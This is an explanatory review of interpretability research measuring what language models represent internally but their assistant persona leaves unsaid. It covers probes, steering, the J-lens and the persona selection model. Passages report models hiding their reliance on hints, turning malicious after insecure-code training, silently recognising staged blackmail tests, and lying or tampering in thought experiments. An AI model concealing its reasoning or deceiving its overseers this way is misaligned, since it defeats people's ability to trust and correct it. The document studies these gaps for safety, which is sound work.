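# Measuring what a language model represents but its assistant persona does not say

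## Why a model can hold more than its assistant says

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. To make a chatbot, developers first train the network to predict text of every kind, from novels and forum arguments to computer code, and then train it further to respond as a single character, a helpful assistant. Users almost always interact with that character. By reading the network's internal activity, researchers have found that it also represents facts, judgements, suspicions and attitudes that the assistant leaves out of its answers. Measuring the difference requires tools for looking inside the network and some account of how the character relates to the network that produces it.

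### Activations and how researchers read them

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer for one token an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likens the residual stream to a memory that all the layers share. At the bottom of the stack, the vector holds little more than the identity of the token. At the top, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what the model is likely to write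 next.

A model computes thousands of numbers at every layer but writes only one token at a time, so it unavoidably holds some information it doesn't write. Much of this information is dull, like the part of speech of the current word or the number of characters so far in the line. Safety researchers care about the information a person would think worth mentioning, such as a suspicion that a document is forged.

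Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of activations. An activation that extends further in that direction represents the concept more strongly. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

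*Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for evil, *v*, by averaging the activations over text in which a model portrayed an evil character and subtracting the average for a harmless character. They then replaced each activation *h* at one layer with *h* + *c*·*μ*·*v*/‖*v*‖, where *μ* is the typical length of an activation at that layer and *c* sets the strength. If the answers turn cruel, this shows that the direction can influence what the model writes.

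*Ablation* removes a direction or component to see what changes. In *Verbalizable Representations*, the researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked the model about it. Switching off a small set of attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, reduced how often the model reported the concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off randomly chosen heads did not cause a similar drop.

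### One prompt, two models

The network at the end of the first stage is the *base model*, and it has no fixed speaker. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continuing the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, much as a page of political trivia would. *Tülu 3 405B*, from the research institute Ai2, describes a model the institute built on the same base. That model gives a self-contained answer to the same prompt: Bush was president, and he served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009.

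Both networks hold the fact. The second also has a default character in whose voice it speaks, the *assistant persona*, or the Assistant for short. *Post-training* is the later training that produces this character. In the usual recipe developers show the base model example dialogues, then reward the kinds of answer that people or other models prefer, and more recently add tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics problems. Lambert writes the preference stage as maximising

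E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β*·D_KL(*π* ‖ *π*_ref)

where *r* scores answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the second term penalises the model *π* for drifting from *π*_ref, the version it started from. The reward grades answers. Nothing in it directly grades what the activations encode on the way to an answer, so training of this kind could stop the Assistant from raising a topic and leave the network's representation of the topic in place.

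Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. An early view held that it changes little besides the format of answers. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* rejects this view, arguing that base models can learn through reinforcement learning to write out full chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

Post-training also changes what the model represents internally. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations*, a user mentions having taken Tylenol, either 1,000 mg (a standard dose) or 8,000 mg (a dangerous overdose), and adds that the pain is gone. Partway through the user's message, the researchers applied the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. In the post-trained model, the list included "safe" for the small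 dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the large one. In the base model, it included "pain" and "now" for both. The two models gave similar replies in comparisons of this kind, so someone reading only the replies would have missed the difference.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, offers an account of how the Assistant relates to the network. To predict a story or forum thread well, a network has to model what the people in it believe, what they want and how they talk. Pre-training, the first stage, therefore teaches the network many characters. Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.

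The formal statement in *The persona selection model* describes this as updating on evidence. Pre-training supplies a prior distribution over the characters that the Assistant might be. Each training example, a prompt *x* with an answer *y*, then raises the weight of the characters who would say *y* in response to *x*. Written as Bayes' rule, this is roughly

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × ∏ P(*y* | *x*, persona)

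After training, the model still has a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and the context of a conversation can shift which one appears. If this is right, we should expect the network to hold things the Assistant doesn't say, just as a novelist knows things that a character doesn't know or would never say.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the general idea is original. The pseudonymous writer janus had argued in "Simulators" (2022) that a language model simulates characters and is not the same as any of them, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots in terms of role-play in 2023.

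The best evidence for the account is how training generalises. When researchers train a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code that the user didn't ask for, it also starts to generate statements that it wants to harm people or take over the world. When they reword the training prompts so that the user asks for insecure code, training on the same code doesn't cause this broader change. The difference would be odd if training only instilled a habit, but it makes sense if each example is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is, because only a malicious or subversive person sabotages code unasked.

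Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that post-training had no evident reason to encourage. For example, Claude refers to "our ancestors" when explaining sugar cravings. When the researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with half a sentence about concealing a secret goal, the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, the stock ambition of rogue AIs in thought experiments and stories. They think it extremely implausible that training gave Claude any such goal. This matters when looking for unspoken content, because a prompt that invites a dark secret may produce one taken from fiction.

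The third body of evidence is that, inside the network, the Assistant draws on the same representations as other characters. One feature that strongly controls misbehaviour in a badly trained GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its default character, already exists in base models.

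Other groups have since reported consistent results. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite, humorous) from successive snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and these early directions still steered the finished, post-trained model. Most of the suppression of these traits happened in the stage of post-training that uses preferences between answers. The means of expressing the traits therefore survive post-training, but because steering itself introduces the trait, the result does not show that the finished model has an evil attitude in ordinary use. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotion probes distinguish their targets equally well in base models and in instruction-tuned versions, so the encoding of emotion predates the Assistant.

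*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added desired values to the pre-training text from the first token. On a multiple-choice test of those values, the resulting base model scored 52.1% and an ordinary one scored 49.3%, a difference well within chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training had tied the values to the Assistant. A base model can evidently hold something that barely shows in its test answers.

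The persona account includes several reservations: post-training teaches new abilities, the Assistant varies with context, and models sometimes drop the character altogether. Some internal features exist only in post-trained models, though in one study these came to under 1%. Representations left over from pre-training may also be the easiest to interpret, in which case current methods would overstate how much carries over.

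Models also produce outputs that no human character would. Some have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes in its reasoning and no in its response, then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network portraying the Assistant badly, as when an author's own factual mistake ends up in a character's lines. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory that can explain every strange output as poor portrayal is hard to test. Successful predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence than these explanations.

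### Whether anything besides the Assistant has aims

The largest open question in the account is whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in the system. Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers. At one end, the network is a *shoggoth*, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals, plays the part for its own reasons, and could in principle stop. At the other end, the network is like an *operating system* running a simulation, and any goals that appear belong to the simulated characters. The *router* view falls between these. On this view, post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. If training rewarded long conversations, the router could learn to switch to whichever character kept the user talking, and the system would pursue engagement even though no character wanted that.

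In two further possibilities, the hidden agency is still human-like. An *actor*, itself a character, might be playing the Assistant and might distort the role for its own ends. Or the network might behave like an *author* steering a story in a particular direction, so that a sincerely helpful Assistant moves towards corruption without planning to.

These views differ on what silence means, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose a network can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial would be sincere. The network contains the Olympic results and the user reads the same denial either way, but a search for signs of lying could detect Alice's lie and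 miss the switch to Bob.

Experiments have so far done little to decide between the views. In one, a user says that a coin toss will decide Claude's task. Heads means a probability problem about dice, and tails means a script to poison a city's water supply. The text breaks off as the coin lands, and the model has to continue the user's sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it favoured the outcome that led to the task it prefers, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. This is evidence against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text, but several other views could explain it. A shoggoth might have absorbed the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits might carry over into everything an operating system runs, or an author might favour stories in which the Assistant gets what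 it prefers.

Some writers doubt that the Assistant is just one character among many. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* recounts an exchange in which the philosopher David Chalmers maintained that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it. Lindsey asked whether a model writing John F. Kennedy's lines would then realise Kennedy. The post argues that the two cases differ, because a system that took itself for Kennedy would keep encountering contrary evidence, whereas one that takes itself for an AI assistant finds the users and Python interpreters it expects. *On the functional self of LLMs*, from 2025, leaves open whether the model has a lasting character distinct from the Assistant, has fully internalised the Assistant, or has no stable self at all.

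*Verbalizable Representations* cites work showing that the same directions in a model's activations encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant. A researcher who is measuring unspoken attitudes and finds anger in the activations therefore can't tell from that alone whose anger it is.

### The search for latent knowledge

Before ChatGPT was released, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem of finding out what a model represents but does not say. It imagines a vault that holds a diamond. One network predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the network has to represent the tampering somewhere, even though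 the video shows the diamond still in the vault.

The obvious remedy is to train a second output, a "reporter", to answer questions about what is actually happening. People can check its answers only in cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would pass that check. A *direct translator* puts the network's representation of events into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both answer every training question correctly, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce the translator rather than the simulator. Their answers differ in exactly the cases where the tampering is too clever for people to spot. A version of the same problem can arise when developers reward chatbots for answers people approve of.

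A year later *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, tried to bypass the model's answers. The method turns each question into two statements, one answering yes (*x*⁺) and one answering no (*x*⁻), and trains a probe to assign each a probability *p* of being true. No one tells the probe which statements are true. It minimises

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

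The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to both. The weakness is that features other than truth may also satisfy both terms. Burns and colleagues removed the most conspicuous difference between the statements, the yes or no wording, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most conspicuous difference may be something other than knowledge.

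In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found cases in which a model's activations encoded the correct answer to a question while the model kept producing a wrong one. They also found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset often failed on others, which suggests there is no single signal for truth.

Those studies dealt mostly with factual questions, but researchers now find more varied content in assistant models. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at that point in the text, but the Assistant left the results out of its reply without explaining why. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario that gave it the chance to blackmail an executive, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". Yet in about 30% of runs of such scenarios, the model never described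 the situation as a test in its written reasoning. When researchers wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option the model disprefers, the lens prominently showed a capitalised "BUT", though the Assistant went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

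## Defining the gap and counting what the assistant says

Saying that a model knew something and kept quiet makes several claims at once, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. People might naturally say this when the J-lens lists "fake" at a search result and the Assistant's reply never mentions a forgery.

### Encoded, used, verbalizable, expressed

Content is *encoded* if some method can read it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Content is *used* if researchers can show, by intervening, that it affects what the model does. It is *verbalizable* if the model could put it into words when something, such as a direct question, prompted it to. It is *expressed* if the model states it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers studying expression have to specify whether they searched the visible answer, the written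 reasoning or both.

An experiment from April 2025 shows that a model can use information without mentioning it. Anthropic gave two reasoning models exam questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. For the cases where the hint influenced the answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another version, training rewarded models for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow them in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

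Here the models used the hint but mostly didn't mention it. These figures don't show whether the models could have named the hint if asked. Testing that requires asking them, as Anthropic's researchers did when they planted a concept in a model's activations and then asked the model about it.

### Turning the gap into a number

For some content *c* and a set of prompts *x*₁ … *x*ₙ, the expression gap is

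G(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ D(*x*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ E(*x*ᵢ)

D(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the internal method detects *c* on prompt *x*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise. E(*x*ᵢ) is the share of the model's sampled answers to that prompt that express *c*. Where the content has a right answer, D can record whether the probe got it right, and E whether the reply did. Researchers define their gaps in various ways, and this formula puts the results in one form so they are easier to compare. It is not an established metric.

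Suppose a probe flags 70 of 100 forged documents and the Assistant mentions forgery in 5 of its 100 replies. The gap is 65 percentage points. If the probe also flags 20 of 100 genuine documents, some of the 70 flags are probably false alarms, and a more cautious calculation would start from 50, the difference between 70 and 20.

The gap is also a net figure, equal to the share of cases where only the probe finds the content minus the share where only the reply does. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, report both shares. They trained probes to read what a user's request demands: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. They also asked each model to state the same three labels, after showing it four worked examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got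 all three labels right on 94.0% of 920 requests, and the model's stated labels were all right on 68.0%. Only the probes were right on 29.6% of requests, and only the stated labels on 3.6%. The 26-point gap is therefore close to the share that only the probes got right. Shares of 50% and 24% would give the same gap but would suggest that the two methods often disagree.

The subtraction makes sense only if both rates are in the same units, and published figures often aren't. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, whose training text is public, on entities that appeared exactly once in that text. The 7B model answered 54% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while a probe scored 84%. Subtracting these scores doesn't give the size of the gap, because the first is the share of questions answered correctly, where guessing would earn 25%, and the second measures how well the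 activations separate correct from incorrect answers. Ye and colleagues warn that the absolute values are not directly comparable, and they compare rankings across conditions instead.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, solve the problem by giving the inside and the outside of the model the same task. For a question *q*, they collect correct answers *a* and plausible wrong answers *b*. Any method S that assigns scores to answers then gets the grade

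K(*q*; S) = the share of pairs (*a*, *b*) for which S(*q*, *a*) > S(*q*, *b*)

An external method may use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. One scores an answer by the probability that the model would write it. Another shows the model the answer and takes the probability that the model would call it true. An internal method may use the activations, and the one used here is a probe. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average grade is higher than that of every external method by a statistically significant margin.

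One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing each answer put only 3 of the 8 pairs in the right order, because it ranked "BMW" first and "Volvo Buses", one of the correct answers, last. Its probability of calling each answer true ordered 5 correctly, and the probe ordered all 8 correctly. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's grade was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external method. The relative difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

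Some of the 40% may come from the probe's training on labelled examples, an advantage the external methods did not have.

### Kinds of unspoken content

What a gap means depends on the kind of content.

- Facts, such as the maker of the B58. Here the user has asked, a correct answer exists, and failing to give it is a fault.
- Assessments of the situation, such as the judgement that a document is forged or that a conversation is a test. Users seldom ask for these, so the Assistant would have to volunteer them. A low expression rate may only mean that the subject never came up.
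- Attitudes, such as the reluctance suggested by the "BUT" that the J-lens showed when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to defend an option it disprefers. There is no outside fact to check such a reading against, which makes the detection rate hard to validate.
- Traits of other characters. OLMo-3-7B keeps a usable direction for evil after post-training, because it can still portray villains. An Assistant that doesn't speak like a villain is not withholding anything.
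- Plain output errors, in which the network works out the right result and then writes something else. Nobody has a motive here, and the remedy may be a small technical correction.

### A worked example: what kind of advice to give

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models adapt their manner to the person asking. It sorted replies to people seeking advice on Reddit into five types. A Healer comforts, a Stoic challenges and a Technician gives neutral practical help. An Enabler comforts without helping the person face the situation, and a Doomer challenges without offering a way forward. On 1,280 posts, 46% of the human replies were Healer replies, compared with between 91% and nearly 100% of the replies from three leading commercial models.

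The researchers tested whether Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, registers which approach fits a post. For each of 1,652 posts, the target was the approach of a human reply chosen by the Reddit community. They changed Enabler to Healer and Doomer to Stoic so that only constructive approaches remained. They then used a probe to predict the target from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They scored the probe by balanced accuracy, the share of correct predictions within each class, averaged over the three classes.

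The probe scored 65.4% and the model's replies scored 30.8%, a gap of 34.6 points. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model represents what sort of advice a person needs but mostly fails to give it.

However, Kumar and colleagues also trained a probe on the input embeddings, the vectors at the bottom of the network, which record little more than which tokens are in the text. This probe scored 59.9%, so only 5.5 points of the original probe's score depend on anything the network worked out from the words. A simple classifier can get the rest from the post's vocabulary. The replies still fall 29 points short of that classifier, so the model gives the wrong kind of advice in cases where even crude cues point to the right kind. This is a real failure of behaviour, but it is only weak evidence that the model made a judgement it did not state.

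The scores for each class show where the gap arises.

| Fitting approach | Probe | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | 64% | 32% |
| Stoic | 75% | 5% |
| Technician | 57% | 56% |

The gap is almost zero for practical questions and very large for posts that call for a challenge. The shortfall for Healer, which is surprising given how often models comfort people, arises at least partly from how the study counts replies. The probe chooses among three classes, and Enabler is not one of them. The judge assigns each reply to one of five classes, and a reply it labels Enabler counts as a miss. In a related test on 400 posts, the judge labelled 44% of this model's replies Enabler.

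The study has other limitations. The embedding baseline may include a few tokens from outside the post, and there is no control task to check whether the probe could have learned arbitrary labels equally well. The top comment on Reddit also isn't always good advice.

Further training changed the gap mainly by changing the replies. When the researchers trained the model to imitate human replies, the probe reached 67.8% but the replies fell to 23.4%, with many turning cynical. Their best method started with model-written replies chosen to match the human approach, then rewarded the quality of the advice. It raised the replies to 44.9%, with the probe at 62.3%. The gap can therefore widen because a model's answers get worse, even if the model represents no more than before.

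Text baselines also shrink the gap in *Structured but Silent*, though less drastically. Classifiers that saw only the words of the requests got all three labels right 83% to 86% of the time. The probe did so 94.0% of the time, about 8 points more than the best text classifier. Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the number the user wants. On these requests, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the text classifiers' to between 36% and 39%. This lead of more than 20 points is better evidence that the activations contain information beyond the requests' vocabulary.

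The model may still have been able to state what the probe read, since the probe learned the researchers' labelling rules from 1,600 examples, while the model had only a written description and four examples. Choo and colleagues note that other prompts might bring out the labels, and that they didn't test whether the models use this information when choosing tools.

### Showing that the Assistant almost never says something

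The other half of the gap is the expression rate, which researchers measure by sampling answers and searching them. When they find nothing, how much that proves depends on the number of answers sampled.

After *n* independent samples without an occurrence, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this rule, known as the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no occurrence in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 50 sampled conversations contain no occurrence, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 samples without an occurrence.

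The samples also have to be independent. Three thousand answers to one prompt bound the rate at which the subject comes up for that prompt, but give little evidence about other prompts. If researchers draw 300 answers to each of ten prompts, and the prompt's wording largely determines whether the subject comes up, they have something closer to ten observations than to 3,000. To support a general claim, they need to vary the wording, the user's apparent purpose and the stage of the conversation. They should also record refusals separately, since a refusal leaves the subject out for a different reason.

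Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, enough to put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of correct answers when none appears. For 7.2% of questions, no correct answer appeared, yet the probe ranked the correct answers above all the wrong ones. They also computed the probability of the reference answer directly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and required it to be below 1%. This calculation works for a company's name but not for a suspicion, which a model could word in countless ways. They used only one wording of each question, so another phrasing might have produced the answer.

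When content has no fixed wording, a person or an automated grader has to read the samples and decide what counts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, applies the rule of three to drug trials and warns readers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. A count of zero in a language model's samples needs the same check. If a grader catches only a share *s* of the occurrences, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*s*·*n*), so missing half of them doubles the bound.

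Automated graders can disagree badly. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three graders on the same 10,276 pieces of written reasoning, all from cases where a misleading hint had changed a model's answer. A search for fixed phrases found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. For hints that appealed to a professor's opinion, the search plus panel gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%.

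Most of this disagreement is about what to count. The phrase search accepted any mention of the hint, while Claude looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer. A model that writes "the professor suggests A, but let me check" has mentioned the hint, but whether it has admitted relying on the hint is debatable. The choice of grader also changes which model looks most open. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the panel method and seventh under Claude. Young doesn't claim that any grader is correct, and recommends reporting the range of results.

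So a study needs a written rule for what counts as expression, and people need to check the grader by hand. They can estimate *s* by testing the grader on answers known to contain the content. They can also read a random sample of the answers it marked as silent, but the rule of three applies here too. If a person reads 100 of these and finds nothing, up to 3% of the "silent" answers could still contain the content, a much weaker bound than the 0.1% that 3,000 samples seemed to give.

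Results also differ sharply between the visible answer and the written reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where one of twelve open models had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the answer and the reasoning for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
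| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss more than half of the cases. The share of cases in the "reasoning only" group ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, found a similar difference by keyword matching, with hints acknowledged in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of answers.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme model, with hint words in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases and in none of its 819 answers. The rule of three would put the rate for its answers below 0.4%, but that bound is too low because many of the 819 cases share the same exam questions and the search recognises only a few words per hint. It would miss "the person asking seems knowledgeable", for example. The list also includes everyday words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which can appear by chance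 in reasoning thousands of tokens long. As Young notes, longer texts give more opportunities for a match, so some of the difference between reasoning and answers may come from length alone.

### Hidden knowledge or a badly set threshold

Even a well-measured gap may have a trivial cause. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave small models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The 1,200 trials came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half were made invalid by a single change, such as a negation or two swapped names.

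Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. By the usual reasoning, this gap of almost 40 points is a striking case of hidden knowledge.

The researchers then looked at the scores from which the model picks its answer. The margin, *m*, is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and the model answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. The margin was above zero on every trial, so the model always answered YES, but it was generally higher for valid conclusions. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the higher margin 88.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.887, where guessing would give 0.5). The scores therefore already contained most of the information needed to judge validity, but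 the cut-off of zero was too low, with the average margin 4.6 standard deviations above it.

The fix is to answer YES only when *m* exceeds a new threshold *τ*. Villuri and colleagues chose *τ* using 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting *τ* to the median margin did equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. The new threshold closes 31 points of the 40-point gap, leaving the probe about 9 points more accurate than the recalibrated answers.

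Larger models behaved differently, and results also differed between the two ways of collecting answers. The researchers either compared only the model's scores for YES and NO (forced choice) or let the model write any answer (free-form).

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with the new threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
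| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model scored lower than the 4B model on free-form answers because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO, and the study counted these as wrong. It was right on 93.7% of the rest. A researcher who compared a probe only with the free-form answers would have found a gap of several points caused by the model's failure to follow instructions.

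Showing the 0.6B model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the margin still ranked the trials in broadly the same order. The base version of this model already leaned heavily towards YES, so post-training did not create the bias.

The study suggests comparing the probe with the model's own scores for the possible answers before calling any verdict hidden, with the threshold chosen on separate examples. If the scores separate the cases well and the answers don't, the answers are miscalibrated. If the probe separates them and the scores don't, the network has computed something that the model's output doesn't show. If neither does, there may be nothing to find. Villuri and colleagues tested the last possibility with a puzzle about an ant that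 moves around a grid. On long routes, the probe and the margin between answer scores were both close to chance for the smallest model. On short routes, the probe reached an AUC of 0.704 and the margin 0.587, so some tasks do have a modest amount of concealed content.

Moving a threshold can't fix everything. When arbitrary letters replaced YES and NO, the 4B model's margin in one arrangement ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. The probe also drew on more than logic, since a probe could still identify many invalid conclusions without the premises in the prompt because they sounded implausible. The puzzles were artificial and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so recalibration may remove a quite different share of the gap in other settings.

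Forecasting is a less artificial case. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the confidence that an 8B model states in its predictions. The two rank predictions equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence. But when the model states 93% confidence, it is right only 70% of the time, and the probe's estimates are much closer to the true frequencies. By AUC, the stated confidence already distinguishes safer forecasts from riskier ones as well as the probe does. The stated values are too high, but a table of corrections could fix them without access to the activations.

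*Inside-Out* grades a method only on how it ranks the answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the grade. A misplaced threshold therefore can't produce the 40% difference, although the probe's extra training might.

The recalibration check needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits facts and yes-or-no verdicts. It can't be applied when the Assistant never raises a suspicion, because there is no threshold to adjust. Researchers can ask the Assistant whether the document is forged and recalibrate its answer, but this tests whether the suspicion is verbalizable. They need to sample ordinary conversations and count to learn how often the Assistant mentions it unasked.

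## Showing that the network encodes it

What a network represents is easiest to measure when researchers already know what they are looking for. They can collect examples of it, train a probe to recognise it, and test the probe on new examples. Building the probe is routine, but its score needs more careful interpretation because a probe can do well for reasons that have little to do with the model.

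### Building a linear probe

Training a probe requires texts with the property and texts without it that are otherwise as alike as possible. Choo and colleagues trained probes to read three labels from a user's request (outside information, processing and changes in the world). They had a language model write half of the training data in families of eight requests. Each family shares a scenario and contains one request for every combination of the labels. Within this half, every topic appears equally often with every label, so recognising the topic doesn't help the probe.

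The researchers then ran each model on the requests and saved its activations at every layer. They used the last token of the prompt because its activation can draw on the whole request and the model has not yet written anything. They trained a probe for each label at each layer, then chose the best layer using validation examples that were not in the final test. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the best layers were 7 for processing, 14 for outside information and 16 for changes in the world.

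There are two common ways to fit the probe. Choo and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates

P(property | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

where *h* is the activation, *w* holds one weight for each of its numbers, and *b* is an offset. Training finds the *w* and *b* that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*))) + *λ*‖*w*‖²

Here *y*ᵢ is +1 for examples with the property and −1 for the others. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data.

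The other method, difference of means, only requires averaging:

*v* = mean(*h* with the property) − mean(*h* without it)

A new activation *h* gets the score *v*·*h*, where *v* is the probe's direction, and a score above some threshold counts as a detection. Difference of means and logistic regression often classify about equally well, but their directions can affect the model differently. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used directions for true and false statements to change a model's answers. The difference-of-means direction had a stronger effect than the logistic regression direction in seven of eight conditions, although the probes had similar accuracy on those statements.

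Researchers then test the probe on examples they didn't train it on. Closely related examples have to go together in either the training set or the test set, so Choo and colleagues never split a family of examples between the two. They also tested whether the probe transferred to requests from five subject areas held out for this test and to 200 requests based mainly on other benchmarks.

On the combined test, the probes for four models got all three labels right on 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. Random guessing would get 12.5%. When asked to state the labels, the same models got all three right on 54% to 69% of requests, 25 to 38 points lower than their probes. Llama's probes did worst on requests that need all three things, such as finding this month's utility bills and paying the largest, with 87.8% right.

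One of the study's labels is whether a request changes the world, judged by the request's literal verbs. "Find a hotel" doesn't count as a change, even if the user obviously means to book one. A probe can therefore score well on this label without the model having worked out what the user intends.

A probe that is accurate on statements like its training data can still fail when tested on other kinds. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained to separate true from false statements in a LLaMA model. The probes were right on 72% to 97% of statements like those in the training data, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. A probe that detected truth should also have worked on the negated statements, so these probes had probably found something that merely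 correlated with truth in the training sets.

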